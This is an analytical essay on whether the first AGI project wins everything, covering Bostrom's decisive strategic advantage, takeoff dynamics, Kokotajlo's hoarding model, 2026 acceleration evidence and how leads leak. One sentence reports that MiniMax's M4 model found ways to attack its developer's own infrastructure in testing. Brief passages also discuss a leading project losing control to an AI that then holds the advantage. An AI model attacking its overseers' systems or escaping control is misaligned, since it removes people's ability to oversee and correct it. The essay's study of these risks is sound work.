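# Competition among AGI projects and whether being first is decisive

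## The claim that there is no second place

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do. Several companies are trying to build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West and DeepSeek in China, and the US and Chinese governments both treat leadership in AI as a national aim. Many of the people involved think it will matter a great deal who builds AGI first. The strong form of this belief is that whoever builds it first wins everything, so coming second is worth nothing.

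Versions of this belief appear in newspapers and in formal models. In the Washington Examiner article *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race*, foreign affairs analyst Sean Durns wrote of the American contest with China that "there is no second place". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race, assumes that the second mover's payoff is approximately zero and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) in support. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a variable for the "winner's advantage", which runs from 0 (being first brings no advantage) to 1 (the winner takes all). The claim that there is no second place puts this value at or very near 1.

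### Terms

Here, a project is any laboratory, company or state programme trying to build AGI. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans and large human organisations in nearly every field.

Definitions of AGI differ, which affects who counts as first. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses the term for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It sets a far higher bar for superintelligence, which should at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. A project could therefore meet one definition of AGI but not another. Axios reported that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra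 in September 2026, the company's leaders and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, were already speaking of the arrival of AGI.

Because the threshold for AGI is so blurred, crossing it first is unlikely to be decisive. The claim that there is no second place is more plausible about superintelligence, and people who make it about AGI generally assume that AGI will soon lead to superintelligence. They usually assume this because they expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better.

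A project's lead can be measured in time or in capability, and the two are easy to confuse. The time lead is how many months the follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. The capability gap is how much more the leader's AI can do than the follower's at the same moment. Suppose the follower is six months behind the leader on the same path, and capability on some index doubles every year. When the leader is at 100, the follower is at about 71, so the gap is 29 points. Four years later, the leader is at 1,600 and the follower is at about 1,131. The gap has grown to 469 points, but the time lead is still six months.

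In this example, the leader remains 1.4 times as capable as the follower throughout. For that ratio to grow as well, progress has to speed up. If capability began doubling every month, then after six months at that pace the follower would be six doublings behind, and the leader would be 64 times as capable. If both projects instead approached a ceiling, the same six-month lag would leave almost no gap in capability. So we can infer little about a project's power from a report that it is "six months ahead" unless we also know how fast the field is moving.

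A first-mover advantage is any benefit a project gets from being first, whether it lasts or fades. Nearly every successful product gives its maker some such advantage. The stronger claim that there is no second place requires an advantage that never fades and leaves nothing for anyone else.

### The five premises

To get from "one project is ahead" to "the others get nothing", the argument needs five premises.

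1. One project arrives first, with a real lead over the next. This fails if two projects arrive within weeks of each other, or if AGI comes so gradually that nobody can say who got there first.
2. The lead grows, or at least lasts. It would shrink if progress slowed down near the frontier while followers kept moving.
3. Rivals cannot copy the lead away or overtake. They might steal the leader's model, hire its staff, work out its methods from published results, or find a better method of their own.
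4. The lead turns into power over rivals. A country with much weaker AI may still have nuclear weapons, factories and allies.
5. The leader controls its AI well enough to use that power. If it does not, the project that crosses the line first may lose along with everyone else.

The conclusion needs all five premises, so it is more demanding than it sounds. Somebody who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion only about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵). At 95 percent each, the conclusion gets 77 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, and the premises are far from independent. A sufficiently sudden jump to superintelligence would establish the second premise and much of the third at once, because rivals would have no time to copy anything. Power over rivals could also protect the lead that produced it. Bostrom (2005) noted in *What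 is a Singleton?* that an agency with a decisive lead could use its technological superiority to stop others from catching up. A defender of the strong claim can therefore reasonably say that the premises tend to be true or false together.

Weaker claims need fewer premises. To make a large profit, a project must arrive first, have AI reliable enough to sell and keep its customers for a few years, but it doesn't need power over anybody. A long technical lead needs the first three premises and can leave the balance between states much as it was. A temporary military edge needs a real lead, a way to turn it into force and enough control to use it, but the lead may be gone five years later. Mateusz, in an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, describes other cases in which the United States "wins" without a decisive result. It might gain a stronger bargaining position and still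 have to compromise, or become able to win a war against China and its partners, but only with sizable losses. In all of these cases, being first is valuable, but second place is still worth having.

The five premises do not establish whether a country ought to race. Mateusz separates four theses that advocates of racing tend to conflate: that AI could in principle give a superpower such an advantage; that it would be good for the United States to have it; that the United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment; and that trying to get it remains the country's best option even after rivals react. A person could accept the first three and reject the last, for instance because China might respond to an American crash programme with one of its own, or with a pre-emptive strike.

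### From Good to Bostrom

The oldest part of the argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In a 1965 paper, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the passage up to the claim that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". Good's full sentence, quoted in Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, adds the proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, which is the fifth premise.

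Good's "first" is part of a comparison between machines and people, not between competing projects. The passage mentions neither a second machine nor who would own the first. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had considered rival machines and reached a conclusion very different from "winner takes all". Good thought it desirable eventually to have only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. Good supposed, half in jest, that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to merge. Good saw this as a possible route to world government and guessed that it would all happen in 1978.

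Bostrom contributed most to the competitive version of the claim. *Superintelligence* introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages great enough to let the leading project achieve "complete world domination". Bostrom had already defined the possible outcome, a singleton, in 2005 as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

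A decisive strategic advantage is a power that one project has over the rest of the world and may choose not to use. A singleton is a world order, and it can arise without a race. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a moral code that everyone comes to enforce, a dictatorship and a superintelligent machine. The last example matters for the fifth premise because, if the leading project lost control of its AI, the AI itself might hold the advantage, and the people who built it would be on the losing side.

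Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises the relevant chapter of Bostrom as a conditional argument that a project gets a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in capability over other projects is big enough. Bostrom did not argue that the first project must win. A fast takeoff, meaning a quick passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, would widen the lead. Regulation, the spread of ideas, government seizure of the winnings and the ease of staying ahead would also affect it. Later authors who cite Bostrom for the flat statement that the second mover gets nothing leave out these conditions.

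Bostrom distinguished having an advantage from being willing to use it, and thought a superintelligence more likely than a human group to use one to form a singleton. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the blogger pimpale, instead includes willingness in the definition. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. A weapon that would kill most of humanity might count as such an advantage for a terrorist group, but not for a democracy that would never fire it. This definition is easier to test than "world domination", but it makes the fourth premise harder to satisfy, since a state can be far stronger than its rivals and still refuse on moral grounds to subdue them.

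### Into company strategy and policy

For some years, an "AI race" could mean either ordinary economic competition or a contest for control of the future. Mateusz says this changed in 2024, mostly because of two essays. *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicts in its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage. *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends that a coalition of democracies use powerful AI to gain "robust military superiority" and then share the economic benefits with countries that support it. Late in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence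 that the Chinese government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

The companies had their own reasons to spread the idea. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which recounts the episode, observes that firms benefit from describing AI development as a race. They may still be right, but their interest is a reason to check their evidence.

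By July 2025, Trump had declared that America started the AI race and was going to win it, as Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) reported. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes the administration's action plan of that month as treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* calls this belief the dominant narrative in Washington's AI policy circles and links it to hundreds of billions of dollars in investment commitments and to export controls. But much of this rhetoric is vaguer than the claim that there is no second place. Promoters of the race also speak of winning research breakthroughs and setting technical standards, and a country can lead in both without leaving its rivals with nothing.

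### Who accepts which premise

Some writers accept every step of the argument, or nearly every step. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* holds that the winner's monopoly on AGI would last almost forever and would be fatal for the loser. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) is more guarded. It finds it plausible that AI will at some point become capable enough for the leader to consolidate its advantage indefinitely, which leaves open when that point comes and who is ahead at the time. Huang, the head of Nvidia, is at the other end of the debate. He said that it "does not matter" which country gets there first, in remarks that Durns quotes in order to attack them.

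Most critics fall between these two and tend to dispute a particular premise. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre doubt that there is a single race to win and count at least five, including the races to bring AI into the economy and into national security organisations. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether anyone can get far enough ahead. It argues that advocates of racing seem to imagine a level of AI that gives a decisive advantage even over a rival just one level below. If the advantage requires a much larger lead, a project has to build that lead while competitors steal its models and sabotage its work. On the second premise, pimpale expects AI of the current kind to need months or years to go from human level to strong superintelligence, long enough for several projects to make that transition at around the same time.

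The writer Dan Wang doubts the third premise in a letter that Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. Wang argues that Chinese laboratories are behind the American ones, but not by years. Unless the advantage is immediately decisive, he expects that the Chinese laboratories will probably follow closely, much as other countries followed the United States to the atomic bomb.

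Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a more general case for overtaking in a contribution to Grace's 2014 discussion. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a technical advantage still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. That is equivalent to a budget of ten trillion dollars, which a project spending a hundred billion could match with only a hundredfold increase. Christiano's objection is therefore weaker against today's largest projects than against the billion-dollar team he considered in 2014, though the principle still applies.

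Doubts about the fifth premise differ from the others because they concern what the winner gets as well as what the loser gets. Axios reported in September 2026 that people inside OpenAI were debating how far and how fast the race could safely go. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that all humanity could lose such a race, and says China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. It advises the United States to work on safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking the race.

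## How a lead grows when AI improves AI

The premise that a lead grows, or at least lasts, depends mostly on recursive self-improvement. In this loop, a project trains a model, and the model does part of the project's research, such as writing code and running experiments. That research produces a better model, or an equally good one that needs less compute to run, so the project can run more copies. The new model does more of the research, or does it faster, so its successor arrives sooner than it otherwise would.

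People still do much of this work, but AI already does some of it. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in METR's *Notes* (2026) that under standard economic assumptions this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. Research output need not grow as much as code output, since experiments also need computing power and somebody has to choose which ones to run.

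The time for one turn of the loop depends on what the AI is improving. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, calls the length of a turn the generation time. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds. Designing a better pretraining method takes months, and designing a successor to the most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades. A follower six months behind is one turn behind if a turn takes six months, but six turns behind if a turn takes one month.

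### What a six-month lead is worth

If each turn doubles capability, the leader is 2^(lead ÷ doubling time) times as capable as the follower. A six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, 2 times if it doubles every six months, and 64 times if it doubles every month. Each ratio stays constant as long as the doubling time does.

For the ratio to keep growing, the doubling time has to keep shrinking. The simplest formula with this property is the hyperbola C = K/(T − t), where C is capability, K is a constant, t is the present date and T is the date at which the formula gives infinite capability. A follower six months behind on the same path has capability K/(T + 6 − t), with time in months. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is therefore (T − t + 6)/(T − t).

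| Time left until T | Leader's capability relative to follower's | Time until the leader's capability doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.25 | 12 months |
| 12 months | 1.5 | 6 months |
| 6 months | 2 | 3 months |
| 1 month | 7 | about 2 weeks |
| 1 week | 27 | 3.5 days |

Two years before T, the lead gives a smaller advantage than it would under ordinary yearly doubling. Nearly all the divergence comes in the last few months before T, so someone watching only the ratio would have little warning.

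These figures assume that the time lead stays at exactly six months, so the follower does not shorten it by copying and the leader does not lengthen it. They also assume that neither project reaches a ceiling, since a shared ceiling would bring the ratio back to 1.

The ratio also depends on how we measure capability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess ratings, which are logarithms of a player's underlying strength. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in rating points, which means their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially. A lead of 64 to 1 on one scale can therefore be a lead of six points on another, and we can't tell from either number what the leader can do to the follower. The time lead, however, is the same on every scale.

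Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, currently grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 3.2 in six months. They leave open whether capability grows in proportion to effective compute or far more slowly.

### How long the takeoff lasts

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with the time between one project starting it and the next, which requires no growth formula. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins, so there is probably one winner. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects can go through it at the same time, and probably none will ever be far enough ahead to dominate the others. If its length is intermediate, either outcome is possible.

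If takeoff lasts two weeks, a project with a six-month lead would be the only one with superintelligence for about six months. If takeoff lasts four years, the two projects' takeoffs would overlap for three and a half years. The speed of takeoff therefore matters more than the size of the lead today.

The argument is weaker for slow takeoffs than for fast ones. A takeoff can last for years and still be very steep at the end, like the hyperbola, so two projects could be nearly level for most of the transition and far apart in its last month. Bostrom's comparison also takes the time between projects as given, although the takeoff itself might lengthen or shorten it.

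### One project or the whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in 2008 whether one project could outpace the rest of the world on its own, in blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found tools that can improve one another. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself and plans to wait until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement do occur but usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

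Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had an early start on perhaps the most powerful invention of the century but did not take over anything. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped them much, because effective tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

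Hanson argued that the best competitor's margin grows if early wins make later wins easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. Trade reduces the margin because a firm that buys inputs from others shares its gains with them. Leaks also reduce it because they let others copy the best design. He thought that farming and industry had produced less lopsided outcomes than some earlier transitions mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

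Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Engelbart's tools helped people but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI that improves AI changes the researcher as well as the tools. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than a human team with good tools.

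The record of AI research since then partly supports Hanson. Genewein and colleagues attribute gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many incremental changes, and less to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind current language models. But Hanson thought such progress took a large community because a small team could not produce thousands of insights by itself. A company with enough AI researchers running on its own computers might be able to. Whether it could get further ahead would then depend on how much of the field's progress it made itself.

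### A decisive lead in a slow takeoff

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted much of the gradual picture but argued that one project might still win. He started from Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 30 percent.

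Kokotajlo used military history to estimate how much a short lead could be worth. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He thought that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. He reasoned that if progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as those 30 years.

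Critics objected that one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined to get so far ahead. Kokotajlo answered with a toy model in which each project produces innovations at its own rate and either publishes or hoards each one. A project can use its own hoard and everything that has been published. Since all projects share the public pool, the project with the largest hoard has access to the most innovations, even if it produces only a small part of the world's total. It also innovates slightly faster than the next project, so its hoard grows faster. If access to more innovations also speeds up research, the gap widens further.

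A project benefits from hoarding research only if the research stays secret and the project can afford to hold it back. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase much less than the pace of research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also pointed out that DeepMind had run at a loss for years with its parent company's support. In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet", and the leader's one-year lead narrows to six months but becomes more valuable.

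At the speeds Kokotajlo assumed, six months equals 5 to 50 years of progress at the pace of the Industrial Revolution, so it meets his 30-year standard only if progress is at least 60 times faster than it was then. His own figure of 15 to 150 years implies progress 30 to 300 times faster. The scenario therefore requires a speed in the upper part of Christiano's range or above it.

Christiano's main objection was that a project that hoards its technology earns less than one that charges others to use it, so it has less to spend on research and falls behind in computing power. In an economy growing very quickly, the investors who could afford the leading project one year might be relatively poor three years later. Kokotajlo replied that a government could avoid this problem by taxing the whole booming economy to fund a secret project. Another commenter suggested that a company could sell a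 service without revealing how it works, as Google does with search. AI companies already do this when they sell access to their models but keep the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, to themselves.

Kokotajlo also thought that rivals would struggle to pool their research while keeping it from the leader, because a large coalition has many members who might leak it. Christiano answered that if the leader could not spy on everybody else, it would have to buy their technology, and it would have to sell something to pay for it.

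Other commenters disputed the historical comparison. One observed that the 30-year figure came from great powers that already held a large share of the world's resources, whereas an AI project with a budget of $1 billion a year had about a hundred-thousandth of the world's income. Most of the explanation would therefore have to cover how the project grew through its first dozen or more doublings. Kokotajlo cited Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with an even smaller share of the region's population and income and ruled it three years later. Another commenter thought that the Germany of 1939, transported to 1910, would have run out of fuel before it conquered Europe, and Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right.

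Christiano's doubts were mainly about companies. He agreed that a major power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and that this could happen faster as progress accelerated.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo wrote that he had later found a more serious mistake, which he thought none of the commenters had noticed. He had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 36 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains one idea a month. The follower is then three years behind. If progress everywhere becomes ten times faster, the same 36 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a lead of 360 ideas.

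He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. The distance between them increases, but if one entered the ramp three seconds before the other, it is still three seconds ahead at full speed. This is the case in which both projects keep all their ideas to themselves, and the table above is based on it. If only 10 percent of the leader's new ideas come from its own work and the other 90 percent are public, it is as if a strong wind supplied most of the acceleration and pushed both cars equally. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the lead in seconds shrinks a lot.

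In the 2019 argument, faster progress reduced the time lead a project needed, which made a decisive advantage look easier to get. The correction shows that faster progress also shrinks the lead the project has. Keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as growing a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. Kokotajlo said this led to nearly the opposite of his original conclusion, at least where progress is spread over many projects. He still thought that a single corporation with 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. He did not derive the 30 percent figure, but the leader's share of the relevant progress is still the quantity to watch.

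### How steep the curve can get

Mathematical models of the loop usually make the rate of improvement proportional to a power of current capability, dA/dt = kA^r. Growth is exponential if r is 1 and hyperbolic if r is greater than 1. A hyperbolic curve has a vertical asymptote, a date at which capability would become infinite. (The hyperbola in the table has r = 2.) In one version, based on the economics of research, r = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much additional research labour speeds up progress and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With a fixed stock of computers, this model gives an asymptote whenever λ is greater than β.

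*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that an asymptote is harder to reach than such models suggest. One reason is that dA/dt need not be a power of A. If dA/dt = A log A, for example, capability eventually outgrows every exponential but remains finite at every date. In general, capability reaches an asymptote only if the times needed for all the successive gains add up to a finite total.

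The other reason is that a project improves its AI in steps, using each finished model to build the next. If each step takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date, and a finite number of finite improvements, however large, cannot add up to infinity. An asymptote therefore requires the time per step to fall towards zero fast enough that infinitely many steps fit into a finite period.

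In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave the example of AIs doing research that double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after it six months. All the later doublings fit within four years of the start. If successive rounds of improvement instead took one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total duration would have no limit, and the AI's ability would not become infinite in a finite time, no matter how much each round improved it.

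According to the paper, generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. It describes a plausible explosion in four phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times shrink and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times cannot shrink further, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off, perhaps because the hardware or training data can support no more, and possibly well below the limits of intelligence.

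One project's lead over another can grow large even if the capability curve has no vertical asymptote. The paper mentions one such curve, e^(0.05t²) with t in months, on which capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, then 30 percent. If a second project follows the same curve six months behind, the leader is about 6 times as capable as the follower at month 6 and about 220 times as capable at month 12. Even a constant speed-up can make a lead much larger. If AI made research ten times faster for both projects, a follower six months behind would be behind by what used to be five years of progress.

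The floor on generation time eventually holds the ratio constant during the fast exponential phase, and the follower starts to close the gap when the leader levels off. If both have the same ceiling, the leader's advantage is mostly gone soon after the follower's six months are up. Self-improvement can therefore produce a very large lead that doesn't last. To gain a permanent advantage, the leader would have to use its lead before it disappears or end up with a higher ceiling than the follower. The paper leaves open whether all intelligence explosions would end at the same level.

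It also warns that a limited stretch of data can't confirm or rule out an asymptote, because many different curves fit the same data. The same caution applies to the measurements that AI companies and their evaluators published in late 2026.

### The acceleration of 2026

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how bad its predictions are. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He acknowledged that the data would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

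*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster.

Other evidence suggests that AI is speeding up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. If capability had been doubling every year, a twofold speed-up would make a project with a six-month lead 2 times as capable as its rival instead of 1.4 times, which is still far less than 64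 times.

Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind this finding. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is the kind of hoarding described in Kokotajlo's toy model, and it shows that at least one leading company thinks its lead depends partly on secrecy.

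The sevenfold figure is weaker evidence that one company is pulling away, because it compares OpenAI only with its own past. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, includes Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. The two curves do not directly give the distance between the companies, since differences in training data and in how models divide text into units change the scores and make them hard to compare (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

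The acceleration may also be partly a recovery from an unusually slow period. OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which makes the later rate look fast by comparison. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. If so, the jump in early 2026 did not require feedback from AI and would not continue at the same rate. The data do not settle whether this explanation is right, but it would become less convincing if the loss kept falling this fast through 2027.

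Pretraining loss is also only a partial measure of what a model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Conversely, the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. So a sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls does not mean that OpenAI's models are gaining useful abilities seven times faster.

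Capability scores for individual companies fit a pattern of alternating leads better than one company pulling away. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist noted after METR's report that OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. OpenAI's acceleration put it ahead for a while, and Anthropic's let it catch up and take the lead. The blogger suspects that both companies got the same one-time speed-up from reinforcement learning at different dates, rather than the whole field accelerating twice. METR attributes most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI research, which points the other way. But even if METR is right about the cause, Anthropic overtook OpenAI during the period when the loop of AI improving AI was supposed to have started working.

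## How a lead leaks to followers

Followers can learn some of what the leader discovered by reading its papers, hiring its staff, studying its products, training on its models' answers or stealing its files. The third premise, that rivals cannot erase the lead by copying, depends on how much they gain in these ways and how quickly.

Most followers start with much less compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.AI) combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. The essay examines whether a laboratory with a tenth of the compute could make up for it by using what it has more efficiently. It could innovate faster than the leaders, replicate their innovations, or use their models to improve its own. Each of these methods narrows the gap only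 if it helps the follower more than the leaders.

Innovating faster is the only route that could by itself put a follower ahead. A shortage of compute can push a laboratory to try risky methods that might save a lot of it, and DeepSeek has found several that do. But AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so a laboratory with more compute can test more ideas. Some innovations, including the transformer, also save a larger share of compute at larger scale. Epoch AI therefore thinks that laboratories with more compute probably innovate faster, and points out that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. If so, followers have to rely on copying to catch up.

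### Published work and open weights

A published method reaches every competitor on the same day. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND, estimates that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a follower whose methods are a year behind needs nearly three times as much compute as the leader to get the same result. Reading the leader's papers would remove that handicap, but a follower with a tenth of the leader's hardware would still be short of compute.

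The leader can stop publishing, as most leading companies largely have. It is less clear how well this works for discoveries that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a faster way to multiply matrices. AI is becoming good at making such discoveries, and companies have published some of them, though perhaps only for the prestige. The leaders would also lose something if everyone stopped publishing, since they read the academic literature and copy from open projects.

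Open weights give followers much more than a paper does, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the finished model, modify it and study how it works. The leading companies rarely release the weights of their best models, so open weights mostly spread what a follower has already achieved. Once one follower catches up and releases its weights, all the others benefit. Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026) that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, could match models like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on its own.

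Companies often change their minds about openness. In 2024 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay called *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Baidu went the other way and opened a model after DeepSeek's success. Alibaba releases most of its models but not its best ones. More recently, Ma (2026) reported in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax had withheld some capabilities from the public version of its M4 model, after M4 broke modern cryptographic schemes in testing and found ways to attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. If stronger models are more dangerous to release, followers may end this kind of leak by keeping their own models closed, whatever the leader does.

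### What staff carry with them

Much of a laboratory's advantage comes from unpublished methods that let it train the same model with less compute. A statement quoted on Simon Willison's blog, apparently from Anthropic, calls these "compute multipliers". A fourfold multiplier reduces the compute needed to train a model from 100 units to 25. Multipliers stack, so a second one of the same size would reduce it to about 6. An employee who took both methods to a rival with a tenth of the compute could in principle more than make up the difference, if the rival had not already found similar ones.

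Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who ranked human sources as the most serious threat to the secrecy of laboratories' methods. The experts thought that even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could exploit former employees or trick current ones. Some very valuable ideas can be explained briefly. The core of the transformer, for example, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Whoever learns such an idea still needs the compute, data and engineers to use it.

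Leading companies can pay more so that fewer staff leave and take knowledge to rivals. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Staff moves therefore probably do more to help than to hurt the American leaders in their competition with China. Knowledge can flow either way between American companies, and it does so easily because many of them are based close together around San Francisco.

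A company can also divide its research so that few people know the whole recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base their five levels of protection on this. The lower levels are mostly ordinary good practice, but the highest include isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Researchers who cannot talk freely to one another are likely to work more slowly, so the leader may have to give up some speed to protect its lead.

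### Knowing that it can be done

Competitors can learn a lot just from seeing that something works. In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made a large advance in predicting the shapes of proteins. Within about seven months, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it with RoseTTAFold. The team knew only the broad outline of the design, because DeepMind didn't publish the detailed architecture or training methods until the day RoseTTAFold came out. On a standard measure of accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 percent and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2 percent. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute.

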